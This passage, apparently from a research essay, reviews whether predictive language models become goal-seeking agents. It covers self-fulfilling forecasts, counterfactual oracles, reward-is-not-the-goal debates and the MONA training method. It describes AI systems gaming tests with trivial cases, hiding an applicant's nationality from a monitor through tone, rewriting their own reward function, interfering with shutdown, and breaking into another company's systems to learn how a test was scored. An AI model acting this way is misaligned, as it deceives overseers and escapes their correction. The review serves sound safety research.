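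The last of these arguments adapts an idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A network with its own goal might imitate people perfectly during training, so that training doesn't change the goal, and then pursue it after release. Cohen and Hutter object that such a network must contain one part that computes what a person would do and another that controls whether the network outputs the result. During training the second part always lets the result through, which takes no computation, so they argue that training should replace it with something simpler or reuse its weights to improve the predictions. They are less confident in this argument than in the others because it depends on the network's design and is more complicated when the two parts share weights.

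The main argument also has gaps. Nobody whose writing is in the training text has ever had the power to control everyone, so we have no record of what a person would do with it, and some people would surely use it. Cohen and Hutter can reply that a faithful imitator would never gain that power, since no human has. But a company can run thousands of tireless copies of a model at once, and what one person has achieved doesn't show what those copies could achieve together.

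*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), which Cohen and Hutter co-wrote, makes part of the argument precise. It proves that if an event would be unlikely with a human demonstrator acting throughout, its probability stays below a calculable limit when an imitator acts instead. The proof assumes the imitator can ask the demonstrator what to do, often at first and then less and less, which ordinary language models can't do. These models are also rarely pure imitators by the time customers use them. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping a reinforcement-trained model close to a predictor of trusted behaviour doesn't reliably control it.

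### When a machine is the likeliest author

Cohen and Hutter assume that the system imitates people. Hubinger and colleagues also think that predicting text written only by humans is probably fairly safe, but they doubt that a powerful predictor will always be predicting humans.

Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. In 1990, anyone who saw an exceptionally strong game could assume that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a user who asks a predictor to continue exceptionally good work of any kind gives it evidence that the author is an AI. When Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 continue an article headed "The future of AI", it ended by attributing the article to an AI writer. That model had already had some post-training, which may have biased it towards this answer.

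Now suppose researchers ask for a paper, dated next year, that completely solves the problem of making advanced AI safe. A good predictor has to consider how such a paper could come to exist. People might write it, with some small probability h. Or a malign AI far more intelligent than people might already exist, with probability a, and publish a convincing fake in order to manipulate its readers. If such an AI would be sure to do so, the probability that it wrote the paper is roughly

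a ÷ (a + h).

With a at one in a thousand and h at one in ten, this comes to about 1%. If the request is so ambitious that h falls to one in ten thousand, the figure rises to about 91%. The researchers would then mostly be reading the predictor's best guess at a manipulative text, even though the predictor would have no goal of manipulating anyone and might be no more intelligent than they are. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to taking advice from a person doing his best to act like a malign superintelligence.

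The obvious response is to lower a, but Hubinger and colleagues find problems with three ways of doing so. The researchers could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, but this can't bring a below the model's probability that a malign AI already exists, since such an AI could have faked the news reports. Training the model only on text from before AI systems were common avoids much of that problem but leaves out a great deal that the model would need to know. Filtering out text by AI systems might teach the model never to predict them, but a single missed document would undo this, and a malign AI could get people to write what it wanted.

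Hubinger and colleagues also recommend that researchers try increasingly unlikely requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, because going further adds risk and no benefit. Work that no conceivable group of people could produce stays out of reach, since asking for it amounts to asking the model to predict an AI. Within that limit, they consider careful use of predictors the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. They worry that a network without goals can output what an agent would have written, but they don't claim that prediction turns the network into an agent.

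### A capable character with bad aims

Cohen and Hutter consider a related danger, drawn from a 2022 short story by Gwern. In it, a language model treats its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. Such stories continue with the AI taking over the world, so the model predicts that continuation and carries it out. Gwern thought this plausible enough to discuss, though not likely.

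They doubt that it would happen by accident, since the most likely source of human text is a human. But someone could arrange it, as the creator of ChaosGPT did when he gave a language model the goal of destroying humanity and a scaffold to act with. Even then, the model is predicting what an author would write, and the author doesn't know how to take over the world. A novelist can write that a machine "seized control of the power grid", but she can't supply the commands to do it, so connecting her keyboard to the internet wouldn't make it happen.

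However, human authors can easily describe fraud. Suppose a developer connects a pretrained model to an email account and starts its input with "Sent messages of a man who stole two million pounds from pensioners". The model will predict his next messages, and the scaffold will send them. A pensioner who believes the emails loses as much as she would to a real fraudster, even though the network has no use for the money. A model trained on text from every branch of law, finance and psychology might also give the character more knowledge than any single author has, although predicting human text accurately favours limiting him to what one person would know.

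The simulator view does affect the remedy. If the aims belong to the character, the developer can change the opening line to describe a bank's fraud investigator, and the same weights will then generate warnings to the pensioners. If the network had a lasting goal of its own, changing the line might only change how it pursued that goal. Developers can therefore block much of this route to agency by controlling the text that sets up the character and what the scaffold lets it do. They can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the model writes the opening line.

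### Forecasts that make themselves true

The second route to agency doesn't depend on who wrote the training text. It opens when a forecast can change what it forecasts.

Suppose a bank's customers read a published forecast of the probability that it will fail. If the forecast is low, they leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 10%. If the forecast is high, they rush to withdraw, and it fails with probability 99%. A published forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be accurate.

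Forecasters often measure accuracy by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The low forecast has an expected loss of about 0.33 and the high one about 0.06. Both are equally honest, but the high forecast scores better because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict.

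A company might test two versions of a forecasting program on many such banks, one that always forecasts 10% and one that always forecasts 99%. The 99% forecasts would ruin nearly every bank they covered, so after a year that version would have the lower prediction error and the company would keep it. Neither program has a goal, and the company wanted only accuracy. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent would be the selection process together with the programs. Over many rounds, the same selection would favour any program that could itself determine which forecasts come true most reliably, and that program would be choosing its outputs for their effects.

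Training on past data does not reward a program for influencing what it predicts. A program trained on records of bank failures cannot change which banks failed by changing its forecast. Pretraining works the same way, because the next token always comes from the training data, whatever the model predicted. If the model wrote the text itself, it could make later tokens easier to predict by steering towards something repetitive.

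It is less certain how a model trained on the past will behave when people start acting on its forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues observe that its training contained no case where taking its own influence into account would have helped or hurt. The historical record includes other people's forecasts and the panics that followed, so the model may well have learned that forecasts can cause bank runs. It might apply that knowledge to its own forecasts and search for one that would come true because people acted on it, which training neither selected for nor ruled out.

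They worry about much larger cases than a bank. Worlds that are easy to predict aren't generally good ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Because users would refuse to carry out a plan with an obviously terrible forecast, the predictor has a reason to prefer predictable futures that merely look good. Even an obviously bad forecast sometimes causes the outcome it predicts. A customer who reads that her bank will fail is right to withdraw her money, even if she wants the bank to survive.

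### The theory of performative prediction

Economists and sociologists discussed self-fulfilling forecasts throughout the twentieth century. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied the problem in machine learning in 2020 and called it performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which a model's predictions influence the world, the world produces new data, and developers retrain the model on that data. Real cases are common. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) mentions the models traders use to price shares, and the house price estimates on the property website Zillow, which affect what houses sell for.

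The central quantity is performative risk, the average loss of a model on the data that arises once people use it. For a model with weights θ, this is

PR(θ) = E[loss(z, θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes that results from deploying that model. In ordinary machine learning, D doesn't depend on θ.

Retraining and minimising performative risk can lead to different results. If the company starts with the 10% forecast, collects the data and retrains, it gets 10% again, and likewise if it starts with 99%. Retraining settles on a forecast that matches the outcomes it leads to, but doesn't move the company from one such forecast to the other. Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk always gives 99%, whichever forecast the company started with.

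A dishonest forecast can also have a lower expected loss than an honest one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it equals what the forecaster believes will happen given that forecast, and performatively optimal if it gets the best expected score. The two can differ. Suppose a second bank fails with probability 0.35 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast probability of failure. The only honest forecast is 70%, with an expected loss of about 0.61. A forecast of 90% would raise the true probability to only 80%, so it would be too high, but its expected loss would be about 0.54. A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore exaggerate. The paper develops scoring rules that keep such distortions small for yes-or-no questions, but requiring honesty would not rule out the harmful forecast for the first bank, because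 that forecast is honest too.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events can always be found efficiently, regardless of how the predictions affect the outcome. He also shows that these predictions are often undesirable. A measure of accuracy doesn't indicate which of the possible futures is better, so someone has to decide that.

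### When learners start to exploit their influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a predictor to change its own data. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score, and revealed if the learner would come to exploit it. Their experiments used very simple worlds, so that a learner's failure to exploit an incentive was unlikely to be due to a lack of ability.

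In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number now, but reduces the error on the first number in the next round.

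Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted zero, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and varies their settings. The measure of success stayed the same, but large populations often learned to make the false prediction. The effect was stronger when replacements were more frequent. The outer process compared copies by their results, and those that had made their future predictions easier had better results.

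The second experiment is a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should have defected every time. It did so under an ordinary learning method, but with population-based training it often cooperated, giving up the half point and avoiding the loss in the next round.

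More surprisingly, Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, continued to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer process. The program mostly repeated its last move, so cooperating usually followed cooperation and earned zero, while defecting usually followed defection and earned minus one half. Its estimate for cooperating therefore included a benefit that came from having cooperated on the previous move.

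Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article were more likely to return. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner, but their readers' interests also drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders from population-based training changed their audience more than ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Exploiting the incentive seems to have required some competence, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

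The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs through different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one program's investment went to the next. This almost eliminated the behaviour in the two simple experiments, though cooperation persisted up to 20% of the time with small populations and short intervals. Rotation didn't work well in the news simulation.

The researchers used tiny programs in worlds built to give the programs a chance to exploit their influence, and the results can't show how often larger systems would do so. They do show that the objective alone doesn't determine whether a predictor exploits its influence. Developers who compare released versions of a model by how well they perform with users have added an outer process of their own, even if they train each version only to predict.

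### Answers that nobody reads

A forecast can't be self-fulfilling if nobody sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering machine that chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. A random device occasionally triggers what *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls an erasure event, which hides the answer from the users. The machine gets a score only when this happens, so it does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden, and its influence on readers can't improve the score.

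If the first bank's customers stay calm when they see no forecast, the bank has a 10% chance of failing after an erasure, so the machine answers 10%. Customers who see that answer also stay calm, and the machine no longer gives the self-fulfilling forecast of 99%. The method is particularly well suited to warnings, because someone who asks about future risks wants to know what will go wrong if nobody acts, so that people can prevent it.

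The drawback is that the answer describes a world slightly different from the one in which people read it. Suppose another bank would fail with probability 30% if no forecast appeared, but a published forecast of 30% would start a panic that raises the probability to 99%. The machine would still answer 30%, and its expected loss would be about 1.2 if people read the answer. It has no incentive either to cause the panic or to avoid it.

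Training is also slow, because if erasures happen 1% of the time, only one question in a hundred produces a score, and users get no answer to that question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the machine's model of the world. Users would then see every answer, but the designers would have to rely on that model to predict correctly what happens when nobody reads an answer.

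Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry, for example by making the machine choose from a short list. This leaves little room for elaborate persuasion. The limit wouldn't help the bank, because a choice between "low" and "high" is enough to decide whether the bank survives.

Hubinger and colleagues see a further problem with language models, because researchers would have to tell the model in words that nobody will read its answer. People don't usually ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange has happened, perhaps that a malign AI has already taken over. Researchers could make this less suspicious by committing to let a truly random number generator decide whether anyone reads the answer, but the model could still suspect that someone had tampered with the generator. An unread answer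 could also affect the world if another AI predicted it and that AI's users acted on the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think researchers would probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI systems at all.

Restricting the model to questions about the past would avoid direct influence, since a prediction can't change what has already happened, but it would also rule out most of the questions people want answered. Ideally, a predictor would never take the effects of its own predictions into account, a property researchers call consequence-blindness. Hubinger and colleagues find this property hard to define because a prediction can affect the world through its readers, other AI systems and the questions people ask next. They are unsure whether ordinary training would favour it. The designers of Scientist AI try to build it into the training.

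## What training on outcomes adds

A model trained to predict a salesman's emails learns to flatter customers because he flattered them. If developers instead reward a model for each sale it makes, it learns to flatter only if flattery sells. The arithmetic of the two methods is almost the same. For any piece of text, training can compute ∇ log P, the change in the weights that most quickly raises the probability of that text. Pretraining moves the weights in proportion to

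∇ log P(the next token in the record).

Policy gradient, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, moves them in proportion to

R × ∇ log P(the text the model wrote),

where R is the reward that followed. Developers usually subtract an average from R, so that outputs with below-average results become less likely.

Suppose a single weight, the logarithm of the odds, controls the probability p that an email opens with flattery. The real salesman flattered in 30% of his emails. Averaged over many emails, the prediction update is proportional to

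0.3 − p,

and the policy-gradient update is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (F − N),

where F and N are the average rewards for flattering and plain emails. Prediction settles at 30% whatever the customers do, because sales appear nowhere in its update. Under policy gradient, if 6% of flattered customers buy and only 4% of the others do, p keeps rising towards 1. If customers tire of flattery and F drops below N, further training makes the emails plainer. So only policy gradient selects outputs for their effects, and it adapts in the way that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

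The factor p × (1 − p) also means that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already. If the model flatters in one email out of a million, the update is about 250,000 times smaller than if it flatters in half of them, and if it never flatters, the update is zero.

Effects can also enter training through the choice of examples. Suppose the company keeps only the salesman's emails that led to a sale, and trains a model to predict them. Flattering emails make up about 39% of this collection, so the model flatters more often than he did. If the company then trains on the model's own successful emails, the share rises to about 49%, and repeating the process pushes it towards 100%. Each round applies the prediction update to a fixed collection of text, but the company has selected that text by its results.

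Outcome-based training also teaches a model about the effects of its own actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) points out that pretraining on text doesn't directly train a model to predict what will happen after an action, which an agent has to do. A model can learn a good deal about this during pretraining from records of other people's actions, but it doesn't try any actions itself.

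### Recognising its own words

During pretraining, a model only reads other people's words, so it doesn't need to distinguish them from its own. The distinction may matter after post-training, because what the model writes becomes part of what it reads next. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether post-trained models make this distinction. They suggest that post-training moves a model from simulating a character towards "enacting" it, which means treating the character's words as its own actions.

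The main measure is entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token. It is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Across several model families, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had written than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages.

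Chat replies differ from web pages in many ways, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and read one another's answers. Each model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The base version of Llama, which had only been through pretraining, showed almost no difference when it read the same texts. The gap in uncertainty between a model's own answers and other models' was also close to zero in post-trained models with about 2 billion weights. It grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion weights.

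To find which part of post-training produces the gap, they tested OLMo-3, a 32-billion-weight model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. The base model had essentially no gap. After supervised training on example replies, a gap appeared, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. After the next stage, which used fixed pairs of better and worse replies, the gap also appeared when the text was in the user's part or had no chat formatting. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then widened the gap somewhat.

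Training on fixed examples and fixed preferences was enough to produce the effect without reinforcement learning, even though the model never saw the results of its own actions. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this surprising and don't have a full explanation. One possibility is that post-training makes a model more confident whenever it writes as the assistant. Its text then contains few surprising tokens, and even base models become more certain after a run of unsurprising text, so the confidence could reinforce itself. In support of this, they found a pattern in Llama's activations that tracks how surprising the latest token was, and changing that pattern changed the model's uncertainty about the next token.

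Post-trained models also settle on an answer earlier. When asked to "think of a food" and explain why it is interesting, the base model named many different foods across 50 attempts, while the post-trained model kept naming the same few. When the researchers began the post-trained model's answer with words about a different food, the model stayed more uncertain for the rest of the answer.

Llama could also report that someone else had written the start of its answer. It seemed to do this by comparing the answer with an intention stored where it had read the question. When the researchers replaced this stored information with information from a question that fitted the inserted words, Llama stopped reporting the insertion. The comparison didn't use the surprise pattern, so the explicit report and the drop in uncertainty have different causes.

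None of this amounts to having a goal. A system that chooses its words for their effects would benefit from knowing which words are its own, but a system could know this without preferring any particular effect. The experiments used short, simple prompts and models well behind the best available. Agents spend much of their time reading web pages and program output mixed in with their own text, and nobody knows what happens to the effect in that setting.

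*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found part of the same pattern by comparing base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained on human feedback. The trained versions were worse at predicting every kind of text tested, including chat conversations, and extra training on the target text didn't close the gap. But on their own text, the trained versions gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. They also reused long phrases across replies, with about 60 out of 100 replies to the same prompt typically sharing a phrase of about ten words.

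Li and colleagues suggested that these phrases work like an outline, and that there may be a fundamental trade-off between predicting and acting. A predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in what people might write next, while an agent needs its own future actions to be predictable so that it can plan around them. They argued for this but didn't prove it, and the models they studied are now old. If they are right, developers who want good forecasts have a reason to keep a separate predictor, whatever their views on safety.

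### Does reward become the goal?

Policy gradient training selects outputs for their effects, but the trained network may not choose its outputs that way. A model that learned to flatter because it was rewarded for sales might only have a habit of flattering, or it might be trying to sell, or trying to get a high score by any available means.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the assumption, once held by many researchers, that a sufficiently capable system would pursue reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising a can and closing the gripper. The press doesn't strengthen thoughts about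 the button, because they didn't produce the success.

The robot may later work out what the button does, but Turner argues that by then its decisions come from computations about rubbish. It could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more, and that it would then put away less rubbish. A robot that wants tidy rooms therefore has a reason not to press the button.

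Training selects for high reward, but that doesn't mean it produces systems that want reward. If a robot is rewarded exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, training selects just as strongly for binned rubbish. Theorems showing that certain learning methods end up with the best possible policy for a reward don't settle the matter, because they assume that the learner tries everything often enough. No robot in the real world could do that, since some actions would destroy it. The policy-gradient update has the same limit, because an action that the system never tries gets no reinforcement.

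Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, disagreed in the comments. He expects that once a system understands the world well, following the rule "do what I expect to be rewarded" will earn more reward than following "try to complete the task", so he expects training to favour the first rule over time. A system would learn to care about the task instead only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

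Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced the disagreement to how often the reward differs from the task. If they differ only in rare situations, such as when the system could seize the button, training may never reach those situations. But if they differ slightly all the time, thinking about the reward is consistently useful. Suppose graders pass every correct program and one in ten of the broken programs that look finished. A model that solves 70% of its tasks and leaves its failures visibly broken will pass 70% of the time. If it makes its failures look finished, it will pass 73% of the time, so training will favour doing that.

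This example doesn't settle the dispute, because a model could polish its failures out of habit, without considering the graders. Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might acquire motives, took a middle position. He thought a system might come to care about the task from its first few successes and then, once it understood its situation, avoid experiences that would change what it cared about. He would say only that such a system won't *necessarily* pursue reward, a weaker claim than Turner's. Turner did expect systems to care about reward a little, as a secondary motive.

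Turner's argument also fits robots better than language models. A robot might learn to handle rubbish long before it has any concept of reward, but a language model has already read about reinforcement learning before it undergoes any. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it.

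### Evidence from reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. The term covers two behaviours with different implications for whether training inevitably produces agents. A model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to do what the test measures. If it instead edited the file that records its score, it would be pursuing the reward itself.

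Most known cases are of the test-passing kind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed how ordinary reinforcement learning can produce such a case, in experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. It got one reward for correct tests and another if its program passed them. Nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. Its rewards were high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

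The easy tests the model writes help it only later, when its program is graded. Rewarding the final result taught the model to set up an advantage for itself one step ahead.

In Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For a Welsh teacher whose expenses nearly equalled her income, it described the finances as healthy. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it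 described the same figures as a cause for concern.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model would have earned more reward by mentioning nationality openly. The model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely tried to. A system seeking reward for its own sake would have mentioned it. This single accident fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens what a model already does, better than it fits the idea that the model was working out how to get reward.

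Direct tampering looks much rarer. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward function, but only in a tiny fraction of trials. We also can't be sure of a model's motive from its written reasoning. "This should get a higher reward" might express a desire for reward, loosely mean "this should work", or imitate how people write about AI.

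Reward hacking is therefore good evidence that outcome-based training can teach models to choose steps for their later effects, including effects developers tried to prevent, but it is weak evidence that reward becomes a goal in itself. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that hides information to pass an assessment can do harm whether it has the score, the task or neither as a goal.

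### Goals nobody asked for

Two reports from 2026 describe models doing seriously unwanted things while working on a task. Schlatter and colleagues reported that some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism when it would have stopped them from finishing their work. In August, METR reported that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had together broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored.

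Nobody had asked for either result, so both are evidence that current models adopt subgoals, as we would expect from the argument about instrumental subgoals. But in both cases the subgoal served a task that people had set. Neither report shows a goal that the models would pursue across unrelated tasks, as the more worrying form of the tendency claim requires. The interest in scoring may point to such a goal, but understanding the scoring would help an agent that wanted to pass the test as well as one that wanted a high score for its own sake. We also can't tell from the reports how much of the behavior came from outcome-based training and how much from the instructions and the scaffold.

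Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that cases like these aren't evidence of agency in the proper sense, which he defines as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. In the Hugging Face incident, the prompt supplied the objective, and the surrounding program kept calling the models, returned the results of their actions and determined when to stop. He accepts that the incident is strong evidence of a risk but denies that it shows malice on the models' part.

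In Shkolnikov's own experiments, a model plays an automated trader that has profited from an illegal tip, and a manager asks whether it had inside information. He measured how strongly two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, favoured the false answer before they answered. Giving them a motive to hide the tip had much less effect than telling them to hide it. Adding the instruction to the motive raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The models therefore didn't simply derive the deceptive strategy from the goal.

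Another of his results points the other way. The models favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. Positive phrasing of the question produced a large effect, and negative phrasing produced a small one in the same direction. If a model's preference for a false answer depends on whether that answer could mislead the reader, the model may be choosing its words partly for their effect. It may also be repeating a pattern from human writing, in which people seldom deny what the listener already knows.

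Shkolnikov's standard is hard for any trained network to meet, because training or input causes everything the network does. By the same reasoning, people might not have goals of their own, since their desires come from evolution and upbringing. He avoids this conclusion by allowing that even bacteria have their own objectives, and suggests that a machine might need to learn through contact with the physical world to acquire objectives of its own. But he doesn't explain why an objective that a robot learns from its surroundings would be its own, while one that a system learns from rewards in a simulation would not.

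Shkolnikov's question about where an objective comes from is still useful in practice, since only an objective in the weights would survive a change of prompt and scaffold. He proposes removing both to see whether the behaviour stops, but warns that behaviour that continues isn't proof of a goal, because the model may simply be continuing the text.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

If rewarding final results teaches models to plan unwanted ways to reach them, developers could stop rewarding final results. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), still uses reinforcement learning, but the reward for each step depends only on that step.

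In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term, so that training favours the action that maximises

reward now + approval now.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can look as far ahead as she likes, but she has to make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. So a model trained on approval can learn the first step of a long plan only if the overseer can see why that step is good.

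The difference is easy to calculate in the paper's third experiment. In a small grid world, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with another box and then score twice. If getting one box in takes 5 steps and blocking the camera to get two in takes 15, the totals are 0.95 and 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera loses the agent 0.01 and earns no approval, since it doesn't help to get one box into the hole. The later points it makes possible don't count towards that step's reward.

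MONA prevented the multi-step hacks in all three experiments. In the programming task, the model earned lower rewards than under ordinary reinforcement learning but wrote programs that did better on the separate tests. In the loan task, it reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't change its decisions. The researchers gave both methods the same feedback, so MONA didn't succeed by detecting the cheating. The model still found the hacks by chance during training, but the training didn't reinforce them.

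The approval doesn't have to be very accurate. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to it and let training look a few steps ahead to compensate. Even with large errors, there was some number of steps at which the agent did the task reliably without touching the camera. When training looked further ahead, the agent went back to blocking the camera.

A model trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than one trained on outcomes, and it can't learn brilliant strategies that its overseers don't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing that move. They intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring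 is usually enough.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. A chatbot can win approval with a single flattering reply. Overseers have to keep the steps small enough to judge, and a very capable system might take a dangerous step that looks harmless.

The protection also depends on not basing approval on real results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision when it finished the task. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that revealed the nationality helped the frozen copy make better decisions and so earned more approval. This could be a serious obstacle in practice, since checking results is often the easiest way to judge a step.

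*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, suggests that automating the approval may be hard. Heath first used the original team's published data to confirm the contrast in a version of the grid world where the agent was a neural network. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while those trained with MONA never did and completed the task properly in 99.9%. He then replaced the perfect approval with estimates from a small trained model. The best of the resulting agents never cheated either, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained his agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, so too little training may explain both the low success rate and the absence of cheating.

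MONA closes part of this route to agency, because training no longer selects a step for its actual long-term effects. It doesn't produce a tool, and its designers didn't intend it to. An overseer who approves of steps that lead towards a finished program is still training the model to pursue a finished program, though by means she understands. The model also has an incentive to make each step look good to her, since her approval is an effect of its output. To remove that incentive, developers would need consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deploying a model's outputs never influence which model is selected.

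## Why people turn tools into agents

Suppose developers trained a very capable model without letting the effects of its outputs influence the training. The model might have no goals of its own, but it could still become part of an agent, because its users decide what happens to its answers. According to the pressure claim, many users will let a program act on those answers because an agent is worth more to them than a tool.

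### A few lines of code

The scaffold that turns a model into an agent can be very short:

```
text = instructions + request
repeat:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply contains no command:
        show reply and stop
    result = execute(command)
    text = text + reply + result
```

For the trip to Lisbon, the instructions would explain how to write commands for searching flights and paying for rooms, but the scaffold itself would contain no knowledge of travel. The model replies with a search, and the program runs it and adds the list of fares to the text the model reads next. If a hotel is full, the program adds that too, and the model's next command can try another.

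A developer can keep a person in charge by adding a line before "execute" that shows the traveller the command and waits for her approval. The system then displays what it would do, as Karnofsky proposed, instead of acting as an agent.

There are also versions in between. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels by how much of the program's course the model determines. Applied to the Lisbon trip, they look roughly like this:

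| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program prints an itinerary |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The program opens the flights page or the hotels page |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The program searches for flights on the dates the model chose |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to go on | The program searches and books until the trip is complete |
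| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model writes its own booking program and runs it |

People can move up these levels without deciding to build an agent. The traveller might first let the program run searches without asking, because searches are free. Then she might let it hold rooms, because she can cancel a hold, and later let it pay for anything under 50 euros. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* asked how anyone would prevent this when each small change seems like a good idea at the time.

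### The slowest step

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will beat tools at getting things done and also at learning. The economic part of his case relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person's review takes a share r of the total time, and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

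1 ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ k).

In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision a share-trading program makes. Speeding up the program can therefore at most double the speed of each decision.

The gain from removing the reviewer has no such limit. Suppose a job takes an hour, with 30 minutes for the program and 30 for the review. Dropping the review makes the job twice as fast. If the program becomes ten times faster, the job takes 33 minutes with the review and 3 without it, so dropping the review makes the job eleven times faster. If the program instead becomes a hundred times faster, dropping the review makes the job 101 times faster. As the program speeds up, the review takes up a larger share of the job's time, even if the reviewer works exactly as she did before.

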